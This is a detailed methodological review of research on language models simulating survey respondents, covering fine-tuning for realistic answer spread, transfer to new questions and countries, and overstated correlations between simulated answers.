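The easiest test keeps the questions and changes only the people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* does this with four small instruction-tuned models, trained on individual answers from the GSS, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. It measures spread by the probability that two independent answers match:

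$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The sum of the squared answer shares is 0.52 for a 60/40 split and 0.98 for a 99/1 split. Dividing the model's sum by the human one gives a ratio above 1 when the model's answers are more uniform than the human answers. Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training answers, the ratios for all four models stayed within 10 percent of 1 on all three surveys.

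Small training sets could make the ratio worse. Qwen3.5-2B started with a ratio of 0.99 on the GSS, which rose to 2.22 early in training before recovering. A model can also match the human spread without matching the human answers, because a 40/60 split has the same $C$ as a 60/40 split. Before training, Qwen3.5-2B had roughly the right amount of disagreement but distributed it over the wrong answers. The median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.32 for every model on every survey.

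The paper proves that the difference in $C$ between people and the model is at most the square root of the KL divergence. If people split 60/40 and the model splits 70/30, the divergence is 0.023, so the difference can be at most 0.15, and it is actually 0.06. A model whose loss is close enough to the minimum must therefore have nearly the right spread. This guarantee only covers prompts on which the divergence is small, and measuring the divergence on a new question requires asking people that question.

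After full training, the ratios were still between 1.03 and 1.08 on respondents the models had never seen, which is good evidence that the models did not simply memorise individuals. But a researcher with thousands of answers to a question can already calculate the shares for most groups, so a model that reproduces them adds little.

### New questions and new groups in the United States

SubPOP is a harder test because the questions are new. Suh and colleagues trained four base models and compared each one's results with those from its own best prompt. Training reduced the distance by 32 to 40 percent on OpinionQA and by 34 to 42 percent on the GSS. For the best model, Llama-3-70B, the distance on OpinionQA fell from 0.138 to 0.094.

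The prompts were fairly weak baselines. One of them showed the model the group's real answers to the five most similar training questions and asked for percentages, but its distances, 0.166 to 0.186, were about as large as those of an even guess. Base models are poor at following such instructions. In tests by Meister and colleagues, the percentages written by instruction-tuned GPT-4 were 37 percent closer to people's answers than an even guess. The trained Llama-3-70B in this study was 47 percent closer. The questions and distance measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training improves less on a strong model's written percentages than on the prompts in this study.

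The improvement extended to groups missing from the training data. Suh and colleagues measured how much training closed the gap between the untrained model's error and the survey's sampling error. For Llama-2-7B, training closed an average of 47 percent of the gap for the 22 training groups and 43 percent for the other groups, which included all the age groups. The smallest improvements were for people whose race was listed as "other" (28 percent) and Orthodox Christians (30 percent).

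A model could achieve much of this gain by learning how Americans answer in general. To check, Suh and colleagues named the wrong group in the prompt and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. People's answers differ more between distant education levels than between neighbouring ones. The trained model showed a similar pattern across six levels, although it had trained on only two of them. The untrained model showed no such pattern. The trained model therefore does adjust to the group named in the prompt, but the study doesn't report how much of the total gain comes from that adjustment.

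The improvement also varied by topic. On a Pew survey about trust in science, training lowered Llama-2-7B's distance from 0.159 to 0.053. On one about guns, a topic no training survey focused on, the distance fell only from 0.191 to 0.145.

Resampling a survey's respondents gives an estimate of its sampling error, which is how far its results would typically move if other people had taken part. For white Americans this error is 0.012, while the trained Llama-3-70B's distance from the survey results is 0.084. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, the model is about as accurate as a survey with 2 percent as many white respondents. For Muslims, who made up 0.7 percent of the sample in one of the surveys, the figures are 0.089 and 0.144, which corresponds to 38 percent as many respondents. Part of the 0.144 is the survey's own error, so the model may be closer to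 the true shares than this distance suggests. A trained model therefore compares most favorably with surveys for groups that have very few respondents.

Adding training data brings diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set gave 72 to 78 percent of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that a dataset 25 times larger would lower Mistral-7B's score from 0.096 to 0.07. The current dataset draws on 53 Pew surveys, and Pew runs about 20 a year, so collecting that much data from new surveys of the same panel would take more than 60 years. Other surveys could supply some of it, if training on one survey carries over to others.

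After training, the instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat was almost level with the trained base model on the Pew questions in OpinionQA, where its score fell from 0.308 to 0.109. The gap was larger on the GSS, where the chat model reached 0.148 and the base model 0.121. Training on survey shares thus removed most of the narrowing that post-training had caused, but it removed less of it on the GSS, which a different organisation runs.

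### New countries

Cao and colleagues trained models on 150 World Values Survey questions and 46 countries. They tested the models on eight African countries and on 61 questions about politics, having left both those countries and that subject out of the training data. Their score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence, so higher values mean a closer match. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with a random one.

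| Llama 3 8B | New questions, known countries | Known questions, new African countries | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, before training | 0.585 | 0.650 | 0.589 |
| After training, random country named | 0.756 | 0.826 | 0.751 |
| After training, right country named | 0.777 | 0.881 | 0.783 |
| Base model, before training | 0.749 | 0.768 | 0.759 |
| Base model, after training | 0.770 | 0.858 | 0.773 |

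Survey training raised the instruction-tuned model's score on new questions by 0.192, and 89 percent of that gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The base model, whose answers had not been narrowed by instruction tuning, scored 0.749 without any survey training. Survey training therefore helped the instruction-tuned model on new questions mostly by spreading out its answers, and much less by teaching it about particular countries.

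New countries were easier to predict than new questions, because the model had seen how 46 other countries answered each question and people in different countries often answer alike. A fair baseline for new countries is therefore the simple average of the training countries' answers. Cao and colleagues report such a baseline, which scores 0.509 on the African countries. For new questions, they report a baseline that copies the answer shares from the most similar training question, which scores 0.381.

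Both figures look too low to be useful. For new questions, the averaging baseline uses what the study calls a uniform random distribution, and it scored 0.360. If this means an even split, the score should be far higher. Against a public that divides 40/30/20/10, an even split scores at least 0.80 under any common version of the measure. The random-country control is probably a better estimate of the average answer's score, because a model that ignored the country would learn to give roughly that average. If so, the trained model beats the average by about 0.055 on African countries (0.881 against 0.826).

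Shuffling the answer options lowered the score by slightly more than that, from 0.881 to 0.820 on the same African countries. Cao and colleagues consider this effect small, and it is small compared with the total gain from training, but it is as large as the whole benefit of naming the right country.

The trained models also made countries too similar. Cao and colleagues measured how much answers to the same question differ between countries, and every model they examined, trained or untrained, showed smaller differences than people did. Suchecki and Florès found the opposite error with persona prompts, where the model exaggerated the differences between profiles. A model can thus have about the right spread within each country but too little between countries, and checking only the spread within each country would miss this.

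*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in its subtitle, that post-training and survey fine-tuning "erase cross-cultural variance". The study trained five models on World Values Survey answers from 12 countries and kept some of its 21 questions for testing. Only one model used plain supervised fine-tuning. The others used direct preference optimization or reinforcement learning, which can themselves narrow the range of a model's answers, so the conclusion may apply less to models trained directly to match the share of people who gave each answer.

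### Later years and free-text answers

Public opinion changes, so a model trained on old surveys may learn outdated opinions. SubPOP can't test for this because 12 of the 14 surveys in OpinionQA took place before all of the training surveys, so the models were mostly predicting earlier opinions from later ones. Suh and colleagues list changing opinion among the questions they leave open. A direct test would be to train a model on surveys up to some date, have it predict the next year's results, and compare its error with the error from repeating the last known result.

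In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tested how training transfers between topics and tasks in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. On OpinionQA, training on the share of the whole US public that chose each answer lowered the average Wasserstein distance on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. A single temperature fitted to the training questions lowered it to 0.17, so flattening the model's answer distribution was enough for a little over half of the improvement. Fitting a separate temperature to each question, using the human answers to that question, lowered it to 0.11. The random split also put questions from the same survey in both the training and test sets, which makes the new questions easier to predict.

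Jo then trained on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested on the others. Nearly every combination improved. Some of the largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19, and Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely topics are related. But Jo compared the results with the model at its original temperature, so training on any topic could have helped on every other one just by spreading out the answers. The differences between topics are therefore better evidence of shared opinion than the general improvement is. Jo used surveys from 2016 to 2019, plus COVID-19 questions from 2020, to limit the effect of time, so these results are weak evidence about later years.

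Free-text answers improved less. In the television game Family Feud, contestants guess the most common replies of 100 people to prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." Jo trained the same model on the share of people who gave each reply, fitting the probability of each successive token, then generated 100 answers and grouped similar ones. The average total variation distance on new prompts fell from about 0.74 to 0.67. The share of prompts where none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30 to 20 percent. The test doesn't cover explaining a political opinion, which is far harder than naming an object.

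Training on OpinionQA made the model do worse on most subjects of a general-knowledge test. Training on Family Feud made it do better on that test, but it then cut off about one in three short stories and left jokes without a punchline. Jo did not test an explanation for the difference. The model has 1 billion parameters and may be more fragile than a large one.

Spectrum Tuning trains models to produce varied outputs more generally, using more than 90 tasks that include surveys, chat preferences, poems and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then lists several outputs in random order, often answers from one person. The model has to spread its predictions across the plausible outputs at first, then adjust them as it processes more of the list. Sorensen and colleagues trained three base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on sources outside the training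 data.

In one of these tests, the models used 1,000 people's earlier World Values Survey answers to predict each person's next answer. For Google's gemma-3-12b, the average loss was 1.50 for the base model, 4.10 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version and 1.36 after Spectrum Tuning. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 22, 2 and 26 percent for the answer the person gave. The model's top answer was right about equally often in all three versions, at 42.1, 40.4 and 42.6 percent. Ordinary instruction tuning therefore worsened the probabilities much more than the accuracy, and a study that scored only accuracy would not detect this.

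In 15 multiple-choice comparisons with the base model, Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss in 14 and tied in 1. Its accuracy was higher in 3, equal in 10 and lower in 2. On free-text data, it mostly matched the base model, tying in 28 of 33 comparisons, doing better in 4 and worse in 1.

### A small human sample and a model

All of these methods need real survey answers, which simulated respondents are supposed to replace. For a new question, the researcher can rely on transfer from old surveys or collect a few answers first. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) studied the second case in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They included a baseline that earlier work often left out, which uses the distribution of answers in the small sample directly as the estimate.

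One study took 20 questions from each of five large surveys, including the European Social Survey and the Chinese General Social Survey. For each question, it drew a small random sample of responses, trained a model on the sample and measured the model's distance from the full survey. The samples alone were an average distance of 0.135 from the full surveys.

| Average Wasserstein distance | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Llama3-8B |
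|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample, no model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Trained on the sample's shares | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Fitting the shares in the usual way did little better than the sample itself, and with Llama it did slightly worse. The sample contains random error, and a model that fits the sample closely learns the error too.

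Distribution Shift Alignment adds a second stage of training that compares groups. It takes pairs of profiles that differ in one attribute, such as rural and urban residents of the same age and sex. It estimates from all such pairs how that attribute shifts answers along the scale. It then applies the shift to the model's prediction for the profile with more respondents and trains the prediction for the other profile toward the result, so that data from larger groups informs predictions for smaller ones.

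The method works if each attribute has the same effect regardless of a person's other attributes. If living in a city changes young people's views but not older people's, the method applies the average change to both groups and removes a real difference. Survey statisticians have long used multilevel regression to pool information across groups in a similar way. The main comparison by Huang and colleagues doesn't include such a regression, so it can't show how much the language model contributes beyond the pooling.

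They report that the method needs 53 to 69 percent less human data for similar accuracy. The average distances in the table imply a smaller saving. If error falls with the square root of the sample size, reducing it from 0.135 to 0.106 would take a sample 1.6 times as large, so the method would save 38 percent. The same calculation gives savings of 42 percent for Qwen3-32B and 30 percent for Llama. Some individual surveys did better than the average, and the larger savings may come from those or from other sample sizes.

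Huang and colleagues also tested the method without any answers to the target question, using Cao and colleagues' test sets. With Llama3-8B, the distance fell from 0.081 to 0.064 on new questions, and from 0.087 to 0.079 when the countries were also new. The results for the two Qwen models are harder to trust because their baseline figures are identical to those Cao and colleagues published for different models, which were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The apparent gain may therefore partly reflect the change of model.

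A trained model can also supply predictions for a difference estimator, which corrects their average by the mean error on a random sample of people. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* trains Qwen3-14B on individual answers and samples from it at a temperature of 0.6. At that temperature, even a perfectly trained model would turn a 60/40 split into 66/34. This distortion matters less here than in a silicon sample, because the correction removes the resulting error in the average.

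The correction must use different people from those used for training. A model fitted to someone's answers predicts them more accurately than it predicts other people's, so a correction based on its errors in the training sample would be too small.

Better predictions have limited value when people's profiles explain little about their answers. Suchecki and Florès's regression made predictions that correlated at 0.44 with people's answers. Using equally good predictions in a difference estimator would reduce its variance by 19 percent, about the same as adding 240 people to a survey of 1,000. A trained language model could do better only by finding patterns in the profiles that the regression missed.

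A model can improve survey estimates more for small groups than for large ones. Suppose 50 members of a group answer a question on which the group splits 60/40. The standard error of the survey estimate is 6.9 percentage points. If a model's estimates for such groups are typically off by 8 points, and its errors are independent of the sample's, the best weighted average of the two has an error of 5.2 points, the same as a survey of about 87 people. With 1,000 respondents, the same model still adds the equivalent of only about 37 people.

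## Whether simulated answers fit together across questions

A model can match the share of people who gave each answer to every survey question and still simulate people with combinations of views that nobody holds. Researchers often want to know how answers to different questions are related, such as whether people who distrust others also oppose immigration, and the shares for each question do not show this.

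### What the totals leave open

Suppose half of a population answers yes to each of two questions, and let $a$ be the share who answer yes to both. The totals then fix the other three shares:

| | Second question: yes | Second question: no |
|---|---|---|
| First question: yes | $a$ | $0.5-a$ |
| First question: no | $0.5-a$ | $a$ |

The value of $a$ can range from 0 to 0.5. At 0.25 the answers are independent, with 25 percent of people in each cell. At 0.5 the answers always match, with half of the population answering yes to both questions and the other half answering no to both. The two populations have the same totals for each question, so entropy, variance and total variation distance cannot distinguish them when computed one question at a time. The correlation between the answers, which is $4a-1$ here, is 0 in the first population and 1 in the second.

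Real people hold mixed sets of views, so most pairs of questions fall in between. At $a = 0.35$, for example, the correlation is 0.4, and 30 percent of people answer yes to one question and no to the other. Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how closely a person's opinions depend on each other. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites Converse's 1964 argument that constraint is weak in the general public and strongest among the politically engaged.

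In most silicon samples, each question goes to the model in a separate call that leaves out the simulated respondent's other answers. Only the persona can then tie the answers together. For two answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ and a profile $P$, the law of total covariance states that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathrm{E}(Y_1\mid P),\,\mathrm{E}(Y_2\mid P)\big) + \mathrm{E}\big(\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2\mid P)\big)$$

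The first term comes from differences between profiles. The second comes from differences among people who share a profile. For example, two women of the same age, education and income may differ in how religious they are, and therefore in their views on both divorce and euthanasia. If each question is asked in a separate call, the second term is zero for a silicon sample. Its correlations can still match the human ones if the persona influences the answers too strongly, by just enough to make up for the missing second term.

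The persona can easily have enough influence to make simulated answers correlate more strongly than people's answers do. If profiles explain shares $R_1^2$ and $R_2^2$ of the variance in two answers, they can produce a correlation of at most $\sqrt{R_1^2R_2^2}$. With the average shares that Suchecki and Florès found, this limit is about 0.19 for people, 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.73 for GPT-5-mini.

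### Five dimensions instead of ten

To measure how tightly all 15 of their questions hang together, Suchecki and Florès used the participation ratio. It starts from the correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between every pair of questions. The eigenvalues of this matrix, $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_m$ for $m$ questions, give the variance along $m$ directions that are uncorrelated with each other. Each direction is a weighted combination of answers, such as a general tendency to trust people. The ratio is

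$$PR = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The ratio is the effective number of independent directions in which answers vary. If answers to 15 questions are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the ratio is 15. If they are perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is 15, the rest are 0, and the ratio is 1. For two questions with correlation $r$, the eigenvalues are $1+r$ and $1-r$, so the 35/15/15/35 population has a ratio of 1.72.

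The eigenvalues always add up to $m$, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations in the matrix. The ratio therefore depends only on the average squared correlation between different questions, $\overline{r^2}$:

$$PR = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

Solving for $\overline{r^2}$ and taking the square root gives a typical correlation, shown in the second row below.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
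|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
| Typical correlation between two questions | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The figures cover the 12,442 respondents with valid answers to all 15 questions from all three sources. Applying survey weights or leaving out personas with missing details hardly changes them. Gemini's answers have more total variance than GPT-5-mini's but vary along slightly fewer dimensions, so total variance doesn't determine the number of dimensions.

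Suchecki and Florès think the models' answers to different questions are correlated because the models use the same few personal values to answer many of them. For GPT-5-mini, the importance a persona attaches to understanding different people was among the three most influential attributes on 8 of the 15 questions, including questions on trust, immigration, climate change and income differences. It accounted for 3 to 17 percent of the predictable variance on those eight questions, so it is one of several shared influences.

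Random measurement error weakens the correlations between people's answers, so it affects measured dimensionality, although Suchecki and Florès treat the two as separate. If every question has reliability $\rho$ and the errors are independent, the observed correlation is $\rho$ times the true one. With a reliability of 0.7, correction would raise the typical human correlation to 0.28 and lower the participation ratio to 7.1. With a reliability of 0.5, the ratio would fall to 4.7, below both models' uncorrected values. Measurement error is therefore a more serious objection here than for the persona's excess influence on single answers. The models' answers are clearly more strongly correlated than recorded survey answers, but how much more strongly correlated they are than people's underlying views depends on how noisy the survey answers are.

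### The same pattern in 28 models

A much larger comparison points the same way, which makes it less likely that the two small models were unusual. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They used polychoric correlations, which assume that a continuous attitude lies behind each ordered answer and estimate the correlation between those attitudes. In the 35/15/15/35 example, the polychoric correlation is 0.59, while the ordinary one is 0.4. Polychoric correlations suit a comparison with models because an ordinary correlation can't be very high when nearly everyone gives the same answer to one question but not to the other.

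Barrie and Cerina measured constraint in two ways. One is the largest eigenvalue's share of the total variance, which would be 0.5 for two uncorrelated questions and 1 for two perfectly correlated ones. The other uses the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is $1-r^2$ for two questions and falls to 0 as their correlation becomes perfect. They found substantially more constraint in the simulated respondents than in people. Removing the part of the correlations that persona traits account for lowered constraint far more for the models than for people. The covariance formula implies this result when personas account for nearly all the correlation between simulated respondents' answers.

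The excess constraint was uneven. When Barrie and Cerina analysed the models' answers along the directions in which people's answers vary, the leading direction was too prominent and secondary ones were missing. If the leading direction were left versus right, for example, simulated respondents would be too consistently left or right, and a smaller pattern, such as favouring both redistribution and strict immigration rules, could disappear.

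The problem also occurs when models simulate philosophers, whose work includes examining their own views. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* describes a study by Shi and Haupt (2026) in which the simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated across questions, and training with direct preference optimization only partly fixed this.

### How far each real person is from a simulated one

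Correlations describe pairs of questions. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compare whole respondents instead. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as a single point, and the distance between two people is the average difference between their answers. They then find the simulated respondent nearest to each real one. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, is

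$$RCG = \frac{d^{95}_{\text{human}\to\text{simulated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{human}\to\text{human}}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the distance within which 95 percent of real respondents have a simulated neighbour. Its denominator is the same distance when the neighbour is another real respondent. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would.

Kumagae and Kaneko used US answers to the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES). They divided respondents into overlapping groups by up to eight attributes and simulated 100 people for each of more than 600 groups per survey. The prompts included up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers, so answers could be correlated in ways that the persona alone would not produce. They used six small or inexpensive models, such as gpt-5.4-nano and Llama-3.3-70B.

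The models were compared with two simple statistical methods. One draws each answer independently from the real group's totals for that question. This reproduces each total on average but removes any correlation between questions. If two questions each split 50/50, the method puts about 25 percent of simulated respondents in each of the four combinations of answers, regardless of how the real answers are related.

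The other method, a Gaussian copula, keeps the share of people choosing each answer and adds the correlations between pairs of questions, without any information about what the questions mean. For each simulated person, it draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution, one per question, with correlations estimated from the human data. It then converts each number to a percentile and picks the answer at that percentile. If people split 40/30/20/10 across options A to D, the 55th percentile falls on option B.

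| Respondent coverage gap | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six models, totals corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

For all six models, real people were further from the nearest simulated respondent than they were with independent draws. The comparison favours the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they tested them on. A researcher without survey data could not use either statistical method.

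For the last row, Kumagae and Kaneko separated wrong totals from wrong combinations of answers by changing the simulated answers just enough to match the human totals. Every model then did slightly better than independent draws, so the models' combinations contain some correct information. The improvement over independent draws ranged from 7 percent of the copula's improvement for the worst model, gpt-5.4-nano, to 27 percent for the best, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the World Values Survey, and from 11 to 45 percent for the same models on ANES.

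The distance can also be measured from each simulated respondent to the nearest real one. On the World Values Survey, Llama's simulated respondents were unusually close to real people, at 0.72 of the normal distance, but they clustered around typical sets of answers, so many real people had no simulated respondent close to them. On ANES, gpt-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b produced some respondents who were unusually far from any real person, at 1.14 to 1.21 times the normal distance.

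Larger samples and higher temperatures did little to help. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13, while independent draws reached 1.00. Varying the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed each model's coverage gap by at most 0.033, but higher temperatures produced more simulated respondents unlike any real person.

Stronger models and more context helped modestly. On ANES, the larger gpt-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly better than independent draws. Including all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt, instead of at most three, narrowed the gap for every model on both surveys. No setting matched the copula. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites a similar finding by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) that a copula without a language model did as well as the best simulated respondents.

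### When a correlation score hides the problem

Independent draws can pass some tests of correlation. After finding promising totals on the World Values Survey, Williams and colleagues tested whether the relationships between questions were also right. Their test measures whether demographic groups with a high average answer on one question also have a high average on another. Kumagae and Kaneko applied this test to independent draws, which scored 0.994 on the World Values Survey, compared with 0.995 for two random halves of the human sample scored against each other.

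A small example explains the high score. Suppose 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of an equally large group answer yes to each of two questions. The group averages for the two questions are then perfectly correlated. The correlation across individuals is 0.16 if the two answers are independent within each group, and 1 if everyone gives the same answer to both questions. The group averages are the same in both cases. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to a question among the members of a group never changes the score. The test is still useful for studying differences between groups, which is what Williams and colleagues designed it for.

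### Evidence that models can learn the ties

Some studies do reproduce the relationships between answers well. GPT-3 came close to the human associations in Argyle and colleagues' test, but its prompt included each person's eleven other real answers. *Beyond Demographics* (2024) found a smaller benefit from a single real opinion. It used a human survey to group 64 topics into nine sets of related beliefs. Demographic personas alone did not align a model's opinions with people's. Adding one belief greatly improved the match on related topics, but not on unrelated ones.

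The best contrary evidence comes from training models on survey answers. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) trained one model on answers to single questions and another on complete questionnaires, where it learned to predict each answer from the person's earlier ones. The first model estimates the answer totals for each question, and the second generates complete sets of answers. The method then weights these sets so that the weighted sample matches the totals while staying as close as possible to what the second model generated.

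For example, suppose the second model proposes 48 percent yes-yes, 12 percent for each of the two mixed pairs and 28 percent no-no, but each question should split 50/50. Reweighting changes the shares to roughly 38, 12, 12 and 38 percent, while keeping the odds ratio between the two answers the same.

One measure is Cronbach's $\alpha$, which psychologists use to check whether several questions measure the same thing. For two questions with equal variance and correlation $r$, it is $2r/(1+r)$, so it is 0 for uncorrelated answers and 1 for perfectly correlated ones. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on European Social Survey questions about personal values. Neither the questions nor the countries were in the training data. The distances are Jensen–Shannon divergences, and lower is better in every column.

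| | Error in $\alpha$ | Distance, single questions | Distance, sets of related answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.470 | 0.078 | 0.141 |
| Trained on single questions | 0.378 | 0.038 | 0.061 |
| Trained on questionnaires, fixed order | 0.099 | 0.054 | 0.075 |
| Combined method | 0.078 | 0.038 | 0.045 |

Training on single questions halved the distance on the totals but left most of the error in $\alpha$. The covariance formula suggests that this error remains because the simulated answers become too weakly correlated. The training reduces the persona's influence toward its human size, and answers generated separately add no correlation among people who share a profile. In the persona-prompted models of Suchecki and Florès, the answers were too strongly correlated because the persona's influence was far too strong.

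With only 1,000 training respondents, the combined method had an error in $\alpha$ of 0.066 on new questions in familiar countries, against 0.406 for training on single questions. But this test is easier than a general survey, because Huang and colleagues checked correlations only within small sets of closely related questions, about personal values in one survey and teachers' confidence in their work in the other. Suchecki and Florès found too much correlation between unlike subjects, such as trust and immigration. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* also cites work from 2026 in which neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

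### What the errors cost, and which uses survive

In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) used profiles from three online surveys to simulate whether people believe and share false claims. The link between believing and sharing was stronger in the simulated answers than in the human ones, and regressions on the simulated answers explained far more variance. This is a different fault from the wrong coefficients and false precision that Bisbee and colleagues raised.

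The error also affects the planning of new surveys. A researcher needs about 194 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 at the usual 5 percent significance level. A researcher relying on a silicon sample with a correlation of 0.38 would conclude that about 52 are enough.

Overstating the correlation between answers most distorts the share of people with unusual combinations of views. In the 35/15/15/35 population, 30 percent of people give mixed answers. If a model raises the correlation from 0.4 to 0.8, that share falls to 10 percent, and a campaign relying on the model would think that voters who agree with each party on one issue are rare. A company using the model to sort customers into types would make the same mistake.

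Business decisions can also depend on such combinations. Suppose half of a shop's customers buy once a month and half buy five times, while half would pay up to $2 and half up to $6. At a price of $6, customers buy an average of 1.5 times a month if the two traits are unrelated, 2.5 times if the frequent buyers are the ones who would pay $6, and 0.5 times if the infrequent buyers are. Huang and colleagues tested a similar decision using a small consumer survey. The combined method led to the highest profit, though its lead over the model trained on questionnaires in a fixed order could be due to chance. The untrained model's forecast would have left about 880 unsold items per 1,000 potential customers, but this could be due to wrong totals as well as wrong combinations.

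Within a small group, the error can reverse. If a researcher gives 500 simulated respondents the same persona and asks each question in a separate call, their answers to different questions will be correlated only by chance, even if the real group's answers are strongly correlated. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found other weaknesses in subgroup analysis, which advocates often name as a strength of simulated respondents.

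None of this affects a user who needs only the total for each question, which a model can state directly as percentages. Suchecki and Florès also consider simulated respondents suitable for exploring the likely direction of results, testing questionnaires before fieldwork and comparing broad segments of a population. They reject using simulated respondents to stand in for particular people or to study differences within a segment.

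*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested one of these uses with predictions registered in advance. Simulated respondents ranked 22 candidate questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. They were much worse at predicting which questions would divide people, with a correlation of 0.31. They anticipated group differences on three of the four characteristics tested, but could still be wrong about individual questions. For example, they predicted that city and county residents would keep their windows open for almost the same length of time, but city residents kept them open longer.

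## Whether a model should answer with a population's spread

The measurements so far compare a model with a whole population, but one could argue that a model should count as a single respondent. A person who supports the death penalty today will usually support it tomorrow, and that consistency is not considered a flaw. On this view, a model that gives the same answer in 99 of 100 calls behaves like a person with a settled opinion.

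### One model as one respondent

The objection that a model is like one respondent does not justify a narrow spread in silicon samples, because a researcher who counts each call as a different person needs the calls to differ as people do. The objection has more force for a chatbot that answers in its own name. Santurkar and colleagues make a similar allowance for models whose views are inconsistent across topics, since individual people also hold views that seem inconsistent. But they don't regard models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting the people involved in their design, so the comparison to one respondent is loose.

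How much variation the analogy permits depends on how reliably people repeat their answers. Suppose a two-option question divides a population evenly, and each person gives their usual answer with probability $s$ and the other answer otherwise. If a person's answers on two occasions are independent apart from this, the reliability $\rho$ is the correlation between them, and

$$s = \frac{1+\sqrt{\rho}}{2}$$

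| Reliability | Chance of the usual answer | Same answer on both occasions | Normalized entropy for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 95% | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 85% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

When Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o the same Pew question 50 times with the same persona, the normalized entropy averaged 0.09. That is less variation than one person would show at a reliability of 0.9. The comparison is rough, because many Pew questions have more than two options and do not divide people evenly. The reliabilities are also assumed, as in Suchecki and Florès's analysis, and could only be measured by interviewing the same people repeatedly. Still, although the objection justifies less variation than a population has, it does not obviously justify variation this small.

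### Whether models agree more than people do

A chatbot with a fixed answer gives it to everyone who asks, while a survey respondent with a fixed opinion adds only one answer to the total. This would matter less if different chatbots gave different answers, as different people do.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15,000 people and 21 language models in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. (A different Zhang led *Verbalized Sampling*.) The participants came from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each saw 20 of 60 everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose the best of four replies. Three replies were prepared to differ in values, with one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced. The fourth was an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3 70B.

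The analysis used two dimensions that describe much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on individual autonomy. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's position was the average of their scores. The models wrote their own replies to the same requests, and GPT-4o classified the values in those replies. Its accuracy on the prepared replies was 80 to 91 percent.

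People's scores centred on "balanced" and spread widely in every country. In English, all 21 models scored almost entirely on the side of secular values and autonomy. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41 percent of people scored at or above the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

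The design probably exaggerates how much people differ. About 70 percent of the requests covered these two dimensions, so a participant saw roughly seven for each if the requests divided evenly. If someone chose at random among the three prepared replies, their average would vary by about 0.15 by chance. The models' averages cover about three times as many requests, so they vary less by chance. The main analysis also drops every case in which a participant chose Llama's ordinary reply, which removes people who were content with what a model normally writes. Neither problem explains why the models all fall on the same side of the centre while people fall on both sides.

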